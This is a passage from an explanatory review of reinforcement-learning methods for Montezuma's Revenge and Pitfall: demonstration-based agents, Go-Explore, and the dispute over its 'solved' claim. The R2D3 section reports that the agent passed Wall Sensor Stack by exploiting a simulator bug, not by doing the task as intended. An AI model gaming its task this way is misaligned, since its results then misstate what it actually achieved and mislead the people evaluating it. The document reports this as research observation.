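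The first task was to align the recordings. Aytar and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same situation would get similar lists. Nobody labelled the situations. The network learned instead from two guessing exercises on three videos of each game:

- Given two frames from one video, it had to guess how far apart they were, choosing among six intervals from "the same frame" to "21 to 200 frames".
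- Given a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack, it had to guess how far apart those were. Atari games make distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, so this exercise draws attention to the events that matter.

The player's position helps a great deal in both exercises, but a logo in the corner of the screen does not, because it looks the same throughout the video. The researchers found that the trained network's strongest responses centred on the player, the enemies and the items held.

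They tested the alignment by taking a frame from one video, finding its closest match in a second video, and then finding that frame's closest match back in the first. If the alignment is good, the final match should be within one frame of the original. This happened for 44% of frames with the trained network and 31% with raw pixels. The network's alignment was far from perfect but good enough for the next stage.

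Aytar and colleagues then took one video of a game and turned every 16th frame into a checkpoint, or roughly one per second. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen was similar enough to the next checkpoint or the one after it. This turned a game with very rare rewards into one with a reward every few moments along the route. The agent never started from a saved state, except when the researchers tried restarting it partway along, which made little difference.

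Their best agents averaged 58,175 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 76,812 on Pitfall. (Salimans and Chen quote 41,098 for Montezuma's Revenge, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.) In both games, the same learning algorithm collected no rewards without a video, and checkpoints based on raw pixels did not help it.

Aytar and colleagues also trained agents that received only the checkpoint rewards and never the game's points. These agents averaged 37,233 on Montezuma's Revenge and 54,912 on Pitfall. They present this as a strength of the method, and as imitation it is impressive. It also shows how little these scores depend on any search for points, since the agents earned them by following a player who knew what the treasures were worth.

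Aytar and colleagues' agent apparently still used the video as a guide during the final test. At every step, its network receives two numbers giving the agent's distance to the next two checkpoints, and the paper describes no version without this input for the main results. Salimans and Chen's agent played from the screen alone.

### Adding an expert's games to Q-learning

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) used demonstrations in a third way. Its agent, a descendant of DQN, has a second store of experience in addition to DQN's store of the agent's own past play. The second store holds an expert player's games, with actions and rewards, throughout training. Each batch of 256 samples contains 192 from the agent's own play and 64 from the expert's.

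The algorithm can therefore learn that taking the key is worth 100 points before the agent has ever reached it. It can then learn that standing on the last ladder is valuable because the key is near, and so on back along the route. A further term in the training raises the estimated value of the expert's action relative to the others, which encourages the agent to copy the expert. Pohlen and colleagues found that removing this term hardly changed performance, but removing the expert's demonstrations severely reduced performance on the games with sparse rewards. The agent evidently benefited more from seeing where the rewards were than from being trained to copy.

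An earlier DeepMind agent with the same two stores had scored only 4,638 on Montezuma's Revenge and 57 on Pitfall. Pohlen and colleagues made two main changes. They compressed the action values with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

so that very large and very small rewards would not upset the training. For example, h turns values of 100 and 10,000 into about 10 and 199. They also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, with an extra term to keep the learning stable. A reward 500 steps away then counts for 61% as much as an immediate one instead of less than 1%.

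With recordings of five expert games of each, Pohlen and colleagues' agent averaged 29,384 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert scored between 32,300 and 34,900. (The Go-Explore researchers later gave exactly 34,900 as the average of human experts, so that baseline may come from one person's best game.) On Pitfall, the agent averaged 3,997 points, while the expert scored between 3,662 and 47,821. The agent therefore did little better than the worst Pitfall recording and stayed below the average human. Aytar and colleagues' agent scored 19 times as much on Pitfall, probably because its checkpoints supplied steady rewards, while Pohlen and colleagues' agent still had to learn from the game's few treasures.

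These scores are lower, but there is better evidence that the method works across many games. Pohlen and colleagues used the same settings on 42 games, and a version with a larger network beat the average human on 40 of them. The method needs an expert's recordings of every game, so the researchers left out 15 of the usual 57.

### What the scores support

| Work | Human recordings | State resets | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Test conditions |
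|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | One game, with saved states | Yes | 74,500 | Did not match the demonstrator | One agent, ordinary rules |
| Aytar and colleagues | Four videos per game | No | 58,175 | 76,812 | Best policy, 200 episodes, random no-op starts |
| Pohlen and colleagues | Five expert games per game | No | 29,384 | 3,997 | Best version of the agent, 200 episodes, random no-op starts |

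Neither DeepMind team reported results with sticky actions, but Pohlen and colleagues ran a different check, starting the agent from positions that human players had reached. Its average scores fell to 22,781 on Montezuma's Revenge and 3,368 on Pitfall. These moderate drops suggest that the agent could handle at least some situations outside its usual opening.

All three results support the claim that an algorithm can learn a long, precise sequence of actions once people have shown it where to go. Salimans and Chen make much the same claim in their announcement, where they write that starting from recorded states means exploration "can largely be bypassed" and that this lets researchers study learning separately from exploration. They concluded that exploration is harder than learning in games like Montezuma's Revenge, but they did not claim that an agent can explore such games.

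When OpenAI announced RND a few months later, it called the method the first to exceed average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, although Salimans and Chen's agent had already scored more than 15 times the human average. The claim only makes sense if it excludes agents that learn from demonstrations.

Press reports were less careful. GamesBeat's *AI learns how to play Montezuma’s Revenge* said DeepMind's models could "learn to master" the game from YouTube videos. But the agent scored 58,175 points, less than a tenth of what Salimans and Chen say expert players report, and it followed a route that one player had already found. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s AI mastered Go, now it’s playing Atari* (2018) suggested that a robot might one day study the surface of Mars from rover footage in this way. The Atari agent, however, could fail any number of times in an emulator, and it entered only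 rooms shown in the video. The Register (2018) was more sceptical, asking in its headline whether the work was "advanced imitation".

The researchers are partly responsible. Aytar and colleagues wrote of "solving" hard exploration games and exceeding human-level performance for the first time, which a journalist could easily take to mean that the agent had worked out the games by itself.

### Demonstrations when the layout changes

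Atari games cannot show whether learning from demonstrations still works when the environment varies, because their rooms, keys and treasures are always in the same places. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) tests this with the Hard-Eight suite, eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where a program generates new colours, shapes and positions for every episode. The team was also at DeepMind and included several people who had worked on the YouTube agent.

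In the Baseball task, for example, the agent has to find a stick, use it to knock an object off a high stand, pick the object up and touch it to a sensor. This opens a door to a room with a large apple, which is the only reward. The agent sees only what is visible from its own position. A memorised sequence of moves won't work because the stick's location changes each time.

Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task. The agent, R2D3, keeps them in a separate store, as Pohlen and colleagues' agent does. Unlike that agent, R2D3 also has a memory, which it needs because it sees only part of the room. It never starts from a saved state. Gulcehre and colleagues trained five agents per task, each for at least 10 billion steps.

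R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did better than the average demonstrator on four of them. The same agent without demonstrations never obtained a reward on any task, even though its design had the best Atari results at the time. An agent trained only to copy the demonstrators failed on all eight tasks, as did one that had demonstrations but no memory.

Behaviour early in training suggests that the demonstrations directed the agents' own trial and error towards the objects that mattered. After half a billion steps of Baseball, no agent was earning rewards, but the agents with demonstrations were already picking up the stick and raising it. The agents without them rarely touched it, and did so even less as training went on. By four billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents earned the reward in almost every episode.

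Gulcehre and colleagues also varied the share of demonstrations in the training data, using 120 agents across the six tasks that R2D3 could learn. Smaller shares consistently worked better. The best share was very small but not zero, whereas Pohlen and colleagues had used 25% on Atari. Gulcehre and colleagues raise the plausible possibility that an agent that relies heavily on a hundred recordings learns the details of the recorded rooms and does worse in new ones.

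R2D3 achieved one of its six successes, on Wall Sensor Stack, by exploiting a bug in the simulation. In this task, a block has to stay in contact with a wall sensor to keep a door open, and the demonstrators did this by stacking two blocks. R2D3 found that if it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed on after the block was gone. As with the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent went beyond what its demonstrators had done, and the score alone would not reveal how. The two tasks that R2D3 failed, Remember Sensor and Throw Across, rely most on memory, and Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that a shortcut in their training method caused the failures.

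These results are better evidence of general skill than a high score on Montezuma's Revenge, because R2D3 had to succeed in rooms that no demonstrator had seen. But the variation was limited, since the new rooms came from the same generator as the training rooms. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each task on demonstrations of that task, so a ninth task would have needed new recordings and billions more steps of practice.

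## Go-Explore in 2018: saved states and hand-crafted features

The agents that learned from demonstrations needed someone to have already found a way through the game. On 26 November 2018, Uber AI Labs, a research group at the ride-hailing company, announced Go-Explore, a program that found its own routes and then trained an agent on them. Lehman and colleagues used it to reach an average of 469,209 points on Montezuma's Revenge and over 21,000 on Pitfall, and they declared Montezuma's Revenge solved. Go-Explore used no human recordings to reach these scores, but it did use the other three kinds of help: state resets, a deterministic emulator and hand-crafted features.

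Go-Explore has two phases. First, a search program explores the game and stores the best routes it finds. Then a neural network learns to play from those routes, and the final test evaluates only the network.

### Detachment and derailment

Lehman and colleagues hypothesized that exploration bonuses had stalled because agents could forget how to reach places they had already been. An agent with a bonus keeps no list of those places. Whatever it has learned about reaching them is in its network's weights, which further training can overwrite, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

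Their example is an agent that starts between two mazes. Following the bonus, it explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. By then the network has lost what it had learned about the west maze. To continue there, the agent would have to relearn the route through the first half, but those corridors no longer earn a bonus, so the other half stays unexplored. The researchers call this detachment. Ecoffet and colleagues later defined it as losing track of areas that the algorithm has rarely visited and that might lead somewhere new. They argue that letting the bonus grow back over time would not help, because the agent could then lose track of one maze after the other indefinitely.

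The 2018 announcement describes a second problem, which the researchers later named derailment. Most learning agents explore by adding randomness to every action, including those that should take them back to a distant place they have already found. If an agent knows a route perfectly but takes a random action 1% of the time, and any random action ruins the attempt, it will complete a 100-step route 37% of the time and a 500-step route less than 1% of the time. Reducing the randomness to 0.1% raises the 500-step figure to 61%, but the agent then acts randomly so rarely that it hardly explores the new area once it arrives.

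The best evidence for derailment comes from a later experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave one agent a count-based bonus for reaching new situations. The agent grasped the object in all 20 runs but could not reliably repeat the grasp. In 18 runs it touched the object without grasping it at least ten times as often as it grasped it, even though grasping was rarer and so earned a larger bonus. After a billion frames it had earned no reward from the task, while Go-Explore had succeeded within 20 million. However, only Go-Explore could load saved states in this test, so the experiment does not separate the effect of avoiding derailment from the effect of loading saved states.

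Other researchers took up the ideas of detachment and derailment, which the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) lists among the open problems of exploration bonuses. Bonuses also failed on these two games for other reasons. RND had trouble saving keys, and Pitfall penalises exploring.

### The exploration phase

The search program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It groups similar screens into cells, and for each cell it stores one route, which is the full sequence of joystick actions from the start of the game, together with the score and a saved emulator state. At first the archive contains only the starting position. The program then repeats five steps:

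1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for promising cells, such as those it has seldom picked before.
2. It returns to that cell by loading the saved emulator state.
3. It plays random actions from there. In the version that Ecoffet and colleagues later published, it plays 100 actions and repeats the previous one 95% of the time, so the character keeps going in one direction for about 20 steps on average.
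4. It works out which cell each new screen belongs to, and adds any cell that is not yet in the archive.
5. If the cell is already in the archive but the new route to it has a higher score, or is shorter, the new route replaces the old one.

Suppose the archive contains a cell at the bottom of the rope in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with a route of 60 actions and no points. The program loads that state, and after 45 random actions the character is standing on the floor near the skull. This is a new cell, so the program stores it with a route of 105 actions. If a later attempt gets there in 80 actions, the program keeps the shorter route. Eventually a random attempt from this cell gets past the skull, and later attempts can start from the far side. No attempt has to succeed at more than one stage, so the work grows roughly with the number of stages, as it does for an agent that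 practises backwards from the end of a recording.

The exploration phase uses no neural network and no reward for novelty. It is closer to the Brute, which memorises sequences of moves, than to DQN or RND. But Go-Explore keeps only one route per cell and spreads its attempts over the whole archive. This difference matters a lot on Montezuma's Revenge, where a tree search with saved states had scored zero.

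The archive deals with detachment because the program never deletes a cell. Loading a saved state deals with derailment because no random action can interfere with the return. The method also handles Pitfall's penalties better because it adds every new cell to the archive whatever the score, so a route that loses a few points can still lead to a treasure.

Lehman and colleagues trace the archive to an earlier algorithm, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour. MAP-Elites stores whole policies and randomly changes them, whereas Go-Explore stores places in the game and continues from them.

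### Two ways of grouping screens

The search depends heavily on how the program groups screens into cells. If every slightly different screen gets its own cell, the archive fills with near-duplicates, but if the program groups too many screens together, it discards real progress. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) warn in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that Go-Explore can fail to explore at all when its cells are not informative enough.

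Lehman and colleagues tried two designs. The first, which does not refer to any particular game, shrinks the screen to a greyscale thumbnail of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Two screens belong to the same cell if their thumbnails are identical. Each thumbnail pixel covers an area of the screen about 15 pixels wide and 26 high. Suppose one area has an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, which puts it in the fourth of the eight levels (96 to 127). If the character's arm enters it and raises the average to 110, the thumbnail stays the same. If the whole character moves in and raises the average to 140, that pixel goes up to the fifth level and the screen belongs to a new cell.

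The second design uses hand-crafted features. For Montezuma's Revenge, a cell combines the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held. For Pitfall, it combines only the position and the room. The researchers rounded the position so that moving a step or two doesn't change the cell.

The table compares the two designs on five small changes. The last one relies on *Submission #6398*, the notes to a computer-assisted speedrun of Montezuma's Revenge. Lobsterzelda (2019) writes there that the second level starts in the same room as the first, with faster enemies.

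| What changes | Thumbnail | Hand-crafted features |
|---|---|---|
| The character moves by two pixels | Usually the same cell | Usually the same cell |
| The skull rolls to the other side of the room | Often a new cell | The same cell |
| The character picks up a key | A new cell if the change shows up at this size | A new cell |
| The character enters another Pitfall room that looks identical | The same cell | A new cell |
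| The character starts the second level of Montezuma's Revenge | Possibly the same cell as at the start of the game | A new cell |

The thumbnail can thus produce too many cells or too few. In a hypothetical room, the character can stand in ten places, the skull can be in five, and the character either has the key or does not. If every difference shows up in the thumbnail, there are 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 cells. Hand-crafted features leave out the skull, which reduces the count to 10 × 2 = 20, so the program spends less time returning to the same place with the skull somewhere else. In Pitfall, if two distant rooms look the same in the thumbnail, the program treats the second as already visited and may store no new cells there.

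Hand-crafted features can also influence which cell the program picks. In the published version for Montezuma's Revenge, a cell's weight in the draw falls by a factor of ten for each level it lies behind the furthest level reached. Before applying this factor, the program adds

(2 − h)/10 + k

to the weight, where h is the number of neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive, and k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at that position and 0 for the others. A cell with no neighbours and the most keys therefore gains 1.2, and a cell with two neighbours and fewer keys gains nothing. The key term favours positions reached with keys in hand, which is where RND had trouble. The researchers knew that keys mattered in this game, and they wrote that knowledge into the search.

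MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic ’80s video games* (2018) described the domain knowledge as human players highlighting important areas, which would be closer to a demonstration. Go-Explore's programmers specified only which kinds of facts it should track, and the program found the particular places itself.

### Training a network on the routes

The stored routes are fixed sequences of actions, and Lehman and colleagues note that even random no-op starts break them. In the second phase, called robustification, they therefore trained a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, using Go-Explore's routes instead of a human recording.

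The algorithm was somewhat unreliable with a single route. Since the search can produce as many routes as needed, Lehman and colleagues changed the algorithm to learn from several at once, four for the thumbnail version and ten for the version with hand-crafted features. They also added random no-op starts during training. With these changes, every attempt to train a network on routes that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge succeeded, whereas in some of Salimans and Chen's own training runs the network had never learned the game.

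The finished network receives only the pixels on the screen, without a room number or key count. It cannot load a saved state, so it plays under the same conditions as an RND agent. But it learned from routes that a search program had found by returning to saved states and, for the highest scores, by using hand-crafted features.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the networks got further than the search whose routes they were trained on. The search with hand-crafted features had completed just over nine levels on average, and the networks completed 29. On Pitfall, the networks fell short of the search. The search visited all 255 rooms and collected more than 60,000 points, but the researchers could reliably train networks only on routes worth a little over 21,000 points, which pass through 40 rooms. They suspected that the identical rooms were to blame, because the right move may differ between two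 places that look the same. The search could tell such rooms apart because its hand-crafted features included the room number, but the network received only the pixels.

### How much each kind of help contributed

Lehman and colleagues ran the search with both kinds of cells, which gives a rough measure of what the hand-crafted features added:

| Result, November 2018 | Thumbnail | Hand-crafted features |
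|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge: rooms found by the search | 37 | 238 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: levels completed by the search | The first, in 65% of runs | More than 9 on average |
| Montezuma's Revenge: network's average score | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Pitfall: rooms found by the search | 22 | 255 |
| Pitfall: points found by the search | None | Over 60,000 |
| Pitfall: network's average score | No scoring route to learn from | Over 21,000 |

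On Pitfall, the 2018 result depended entirely on the hand-crafted features. Without them, the search reached 22 rooms and found no treasure, so there was nothing to train a network on.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the features multiplied the score by 13, and the search needed half as many emulator steps. But the agents differed less in ability than in score. An average of 469,209 points over 29 levels is about 16,000 points a level, so the three distinct levels account for roughly 49,000 points. The other 420,000 come from levels nearly the same as the third. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the networks learned from different numbers of routes and the researchers raised the usual time limit to see how far the higher-scoring agents could go.

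The thumbnail result is still impressive. Without a human recording or any code written for the game, Go-Explore averaged 35,410, which is three times the 11,347 that the announcement gives for the best earlier method and just above the 34,900 that Lehman and colleagues use as the average for human experts. But agents that learned from demonstrations had already scored 58,175 and 74,500, and Go-Explore beat them on Montezuma's Revenge only with hand-crafted features. On Pitfall, even the version with those features scored less than a third of the 76,812 that Aytar and colleagues' agent had reached by following a video.

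Lehman and colleagues report that Go-Explore completed the first level 45 times faster by loading saved states than by replaying the stored actions. Replaying is slow because the program has to play the whole route before each attempt. To explore for 100 steps from a point 900 steps into the game, it plays 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the extra time grows as the search gets further from the start. If a one-day search took 45 times as long, it would last more than six weeks. That might make the method impractical for a small laboratory, but it would not change which routes the program can find.

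The announcement gives no such figure for the deterministic emulator, which matters even more to a program that must replay its routes. Without saved states or determinism, a program needs a network trained to return to a chosen cell. Lehman and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, and the team included a version with such a network in its 2021 paper.

Later work helps show which parts of the method carry over to other tasks. Gallouédec and Dellandréa replaced the cells with a representation learned by a neural network, and reported better exploration than the leading algorithms of the time on several hard-exploration tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, removed the archive as well. Their method, developed at Google Research, runs a group of games in parallel, 32 in some experiments, and plays between 3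 and 20 random actions in each. Any game in which the character dies then restarts from the state of the best survivor. The best survivor is the one with the most points, with ties going to the one whose screen is least familiar by RND's measure. If the character dies in every game, the program goes back a few saved states and tries again.

Mhammedi and Cohan trained networks on the resulting routes with a backward algorithm and reported by far the best scores to date on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without game-specific knowledge. So hand-crafted features are not essential even on Pitfall, where Go-Explore needed them in 2018. State resets have been harder to do without, and their method relies on them throughout. It can also count the loss of a single life as a failure, which uses a little extra information about the game.

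In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) also tested Go-Explore on 189 small two-dimensional worlds with chambers, mazes and dead ends, after choosing the settings on a separate set of worlds. Within a million steps per world, Go-Explore found the goal in 152 of them, while PPO with an RND bonus found it in 4. The archive is useful outside Atari, at least in simulated worlds where a program can reload any earlier state and a grid of positions makes a natural set of cells.

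Carlson's results on Montezuma's Revenge are more modest. With the hand-crafted cells and 60 million frames of search, the median best score over 200 runs was 31,400, and 62% of a 50-run subset reached the last room of the first level. The game is not easy even with these features, and reaching the 238 rooms in the original announcement presumably took a much longer search.

### Why Lehman and colleagues called the game solved

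The case for calling Montezuma's Revenge "solved" is that the levels after the third are nearly identical to it. The networks trained with hand-crafted features reliably completed the first three levels and continued through the later ones, so they had no new part of the game left to learn.

Some players use the same definition. Lobsterzelda set out to beat "all 3 levels" as fast as possible and stopped giving inputs on entering the third treasure room, after three minutes. By this standard, Go-Explore's networks had finished the game many times over. The best of them reached level 159 and scored more than two million points in about three and a half hours at normal speed. The agent still had lives left when the session ended at the time limit, which the researchers had already raised.

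The thumbnail version does not meet this definition. Its routes completed only the first level, and it scored 35,410 points, which an agent can earn without seeing most of the second and third levels. The headline claim of "solved" therefore applies to the version with hand-crafted features.

Lehman and colleagues also wrote that Go-Explore had improved the best result on Montezuma's Revenge by two orders of magnitude and had met even the strictest definition of superhuman performance. Both claims fit the best scores better than the average score. The highest score was more than 100 times the previous highest of 17,500, but the average was about 41 times the previous average. The best networks beat the human world record of 1,219,200 points, but the average score was 38% of that record.

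## The dispute over whether Go-Explore had solved the game

Objections to the word "solved" appeared within a day of Uber's announcement. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published a critique. Other researchers argued about the result in an online forum, where Joost Huizinga, Adrien Ecoffet and Jeff Clune of the Uber team replied. The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* quoted two outside researchers who doubted how widely the method would apply.

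The critics mostly accepted that the networks had achieved the scores. They objected to the conditions under which Uber had trained and tested Go-Explore, and to Uber's comparison of it with algorithms that had worked under stricter conditions. Uber had also announced the result without a paper, so the critics had to guess at some of the details.

### Testing with random waiting only

One easily settled complaint was that the final test of Go-Explore's networks used only random no-op starts, while RND, which they were said to have beaten by a wide margin, had been tested with sticky actions. Irpan considered this a bad comparison but expected retraining to fix it. Huizinga replied that no-op starts had long been the standard but agreed that sticky actions were the better test.

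Lehman and colleagues added two updates to the announcement. On 3 December 2018 they wrote that they had not known about the shift to sticky actions, and they reported how the existing networks scored with sticky actions. On 12 December they gave results for networks also trained with them.

| Network | No-op starts | Sticky actions, no retraining | Sticky actions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
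| Montezuma's Revenge, thumbnail | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, hand-crafted features | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, hand-crafted features | Over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

(The 3 December update has 19,540 and 72,543 the wrong way round. Huizinga gave 19,540 as the score of the thumbnail network.)

Without retraining, the best Montezuma's Revenge networks lost 85% of their score, about as much as Salimans and Chen's agent had, so the critics were right that no-op starts had hidden a good deal of brittleness. Retraining restored almost the whole score in two of the three cases and 60% of it in the third, where the networks now reached level 18 on average, still far beyond the three distinct levels. One network scored 64,616 in a single game of Pitfall after training on a route that scored only 22,505, which Lehman and colleagues took as evidence that it had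 learned skills it could use elsewhere. But the average score was 20,527, lower than that of the route, so such games must have been unusual.

### Training in an emulator that never varies

The retrained networks did not satisfy everyone. One commenter said the issue was whether the team could have trained with sticky actions from the start. Go-Explore finds its way through the game by searching in an emulator without randomness.

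Huizinga and Ecoffet defended this on practical grounds. Almost any simulator can be made to repeat itself exactly, because a formula generates its random events from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same events. Engineers often train robots in simulators first, since existing algorithms need far too many attempts to learn on real machines. Lehman and colleagues gave the example of a robot that looks for survivors after a natural disaster. They argued that if the finished robot is reliable, nobody should care whether its training began in a simulator with the randomness switched off.

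Irpan doubted that a solution found this way would always work once randomness was restored, and he used archery to illustrate the problem. One target has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points, and another has a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air, an archer who can repeat a perfect shot should always choose the tiny one. If wind reduces the chance of a hit to 10% for the tiny bullseye and 90% for the wide one, the expected scores are 10 and 45, so the wide one is the better choice. A search in still air will nevertheless find a route to the tiny bullseye, and the network will then have to practise a shot that nobody can make reliably in wind.

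A forum commenter made a similar point about poker, where the seed determines the cards. A search that always used the same seed would memorise which hands win and learn nothing about playing well. Huizinga conceded that poker was a poor match for Go-Explore, but suggested searching with several seeds, so that the network would have examples of what to do in different situations. Another commenter proposed deleting from the archive any place that a network could not learn to reach again.

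How much this matters depends on how random the task is. Sticky actions add only mild randomness, and the December results show that routes found in a deterministic emulator remained useful on both games when sticky actions were applied. The results do not show that such routes would remain useful under greater randomness, such as strong wind or shuffled cards.

The researchers quoted by The Register focused on the move from simulators to the real world. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI noted that many simulators show the agent the complete state and pause while it computes its next action, neither of which happens with a physical robot. Julian Togelius, who studied AI for games, thought the method might suit robots in a warehouse whose layout stays the same.

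### Rivals without saved states

Irpan was more troubled by Go-Explore's ability to start from any saved position, both while searching and while training the network. He cited work by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues on simulated robots, in which starting from a wider range of positions improved results more than almost any change to the algorithm or the network. RND had no such help, so he thought the comparison needed a major caveat.

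A commenter in the forum compared Go-Explore with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which also searches ahead with a perfect model of its game. In Go, however, having a perfect model only means knowing the rules. An Atari program is supposed to learn for itself what its actions do, and most researchers had followed this rule. The commenter added that stronger results would no doubt exist already if those researchers had thought it fair to use a perfect model.

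Clune replied that others had already tried and failed to exploit a perfect copy of the game. The planning programs in the 2013 paper on the Arcade Learning Environment had scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The best previous results came from algorithms without saved states, so he considered it fair to compare Go-Explore with those. The commenter answered that Uber's chart still made the other algorithms look weak through an unfair comparison.

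Two lesser-known results help to settle this. *Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) applied planning methods to the Atari emulator, including one called Iterated Width. In its simplest form, this method searches outwards from the current position and keeps a state only if some byte of the console's memory has a value the search has not yet seen in that byte. The memory has 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, so at most 128 × 256 = 32,768 states can pass this test, which keeps the search manageable. The method contains no information about any particular game, and it reportedly scored 540 on Montezuma's Revenge.

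The other result comes from a bachelor's thesis at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, *Solving Montezuma's Revenge with Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2016), which added rules written for this game to a search. The search did not explore the same position in the same room twice, unless the character kept dying and might need to wait for an obstacle to move. Another rule penalized opening certain doors, because the search otherwise wasted keys on them. With these rules the search scored 14,900. Garriga Alonso described this as the most a player can earn without finishing the first level, and as the result of "cheating".

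| Search with saved states | Rules or features for this game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planners in the 2013 paper | No | 0 |
| Iterated Width, 2015 | No | 540 |
| Garriga Alonso's search, 2016 | Yes | 14,900 |

Saved states alone did not make the game easy. But combined with a few rules about rooms and doors, they took a student's program past 11,347, the average that Uber quoted two years later as the best so far. The critics therefore had a point that the comparison with RND does not show how much the extra help contributed. Clune was also right that no earlier planner had scored nearly as high. Without hand-crafted features, Go-Explore's average was about 65 times Iterated Width's score, and with them it was about 31 times Garriga Alonso's, although no industrial laboratory backed either of those earlier programs.

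### Search and the thumbnail

Several critics thought Go-Explore should not count as reinforcement learning. Togelius told The Register that it "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead". A forum commenter called the method exhaustive search followed by imitation, and added that everyone already knew imitation worked.

A commenter who specialised in search algorithms explained that the usual term for exhaustive search is systematic search, which is certain to find a solution to a deterministic problem if one can be reached. Go-Explore offers no such guarantee, because it picks its starting points and actions at random and keeps a limited number of cells, so "exhaustive" is not quite the right word for it. The same commenter placed it close to known methods such as frontier search, which suggests that parts of the idea were older than the announcement implied.

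Huizinga accepted that the method resembled exhaustive search. But he argued that a search through every combination of player, hazards and items would never finish, and that Go-Explore works because it treats many of these combinations as the same cell.

This reply makes the grouping of screens crucial, and another commenter had already called the 11-by-8 thumbnail used for it "a very domain specific hack". In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the change on the screen comes from the character's own movement, so the thumbnail in effect records the character's position. It would not do so in a 3D game, where the whole picture shifts whenever the player turns, and Huizinga agreed that it would probably do poorly there. He wrote that the team had expected to need something more sophisticated and was surprised by how well the thumbnail worked. He maintained that it was not domain knowledge, because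 the same code runs on every Atari game.

Both descriptions are accurate. The thumbnail contains no facts about Montezuma's Revenge, but the team had also tried it on Pitfall, where the agent found no treasure. As with the exploration bonuses, a method can be general in form and still suit one game much better than others.

### Which problem the game was meant to pose

In the 3 December update, Lehman and colleagues proposed splitting the benchmark into two versions, one requiring randomness only in the final test and the other requiring it in training as well. They claimed the record on the first version. They acknowledged that they had not tried the second, where RND held the record, but the word "solved" remained in the headline.

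Irpan explained the disagreement by placing benchmarks on a spectrum. At one end are challenges such as chess, Go and self-driving cars, where people want the problem solved and hardly mind how. At the other end are simple control exercises such as Mountain Car, in which a program must rock an underpowered car out of a valley. A method that is given the physics solves these at once, so they are interesting only as tests of algorithms that must work without it. Irpan placed most reinforcement learning benchmarks nearer to Mountain Car, because researchers deliberately ignore certain details, hoping that their algorithms will then work on future problems.

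On this view, Go-Explore had solved a version of Montezuma's Revenge, but not the one Irpan had wanted solved. He compared it with an earlier program that scored a million points on Ms. Pac-Man, where the human record was 266,330. That program saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them when the level came up again. Without this trick it scored about 25,000. Irpan liked the ideas behind both projects but disliked the emphasis on large numbers in their publicity, and he wrote that Uber's announcement made him feel "clickbaited".

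Some forum users took the opposite view. One complained that researchers make problems artificially hard until only reinforcement learning can solve them, and pointed out that access to a simulator could save a game developer an enormous amount of computing. Another replied that the restrictions exist because the aim is to build general agents that need as few assumptions as possible, and hardly anyone wants Montezuma's Revenge solved for its own sake.

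The platform's history partly supports each side. Its designers wanted a test of general competence, which favours Irpan's reading. But from the beginning they also let programs save and restore the emulator's state, so Uber broke no rule by doing it. The 2013 paper did, however, report results for planning programs separately from those for learning programs, and the quarrel would have been much smaller if Uber had done the same.

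### What changed in 2021

The 2021 *Nature* paper addressed some of the objections. Ecoffet and colleagues trained and tested their networks with sticky actions, although the search that found the routes still ran without them. They also replaced the fixed thumbnail with one that adapts to each game.

The program keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent screens. At regular intervals it tries out different widths, heights and numbers of grey levels, and checks how each setting would divide the sample into cells. It gives each setting the score

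O = H / L, where L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces, and T is a target number. L equals 1 when the target is met and grows as n moves away from it. H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells:

H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ) / log(n)

where pᵢ is the share of the screens in cell i. H equals 1 if all cells are equally full and approaches 0 if nearly everything falls into one. For a target of 100 cells, the formula gives:

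| Division of the sample | H | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells, equally full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 cells, equally full | 1 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 100 cells, half of all screens in one of them | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 400 cells, equally full | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The program adopts the setting with the highest score, so nobody has to look at the game first. This removes the suspicion that the team picked 11 by 8 because it suited Montezuma's Revenge.

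With this thumbnail the search found routes that beat the average human on all 55 Atari games in a widely used software package. Training networks was much more expensive, so Ecoffet and colleagues did that for only eleven games, those that researchers regarded as hard to explore or on which the best algorithms were still below human level. These are the averages with sticky actions:

| Game | Go-Explore, no hand-crafted features | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
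|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 1,383 | 2,630 |
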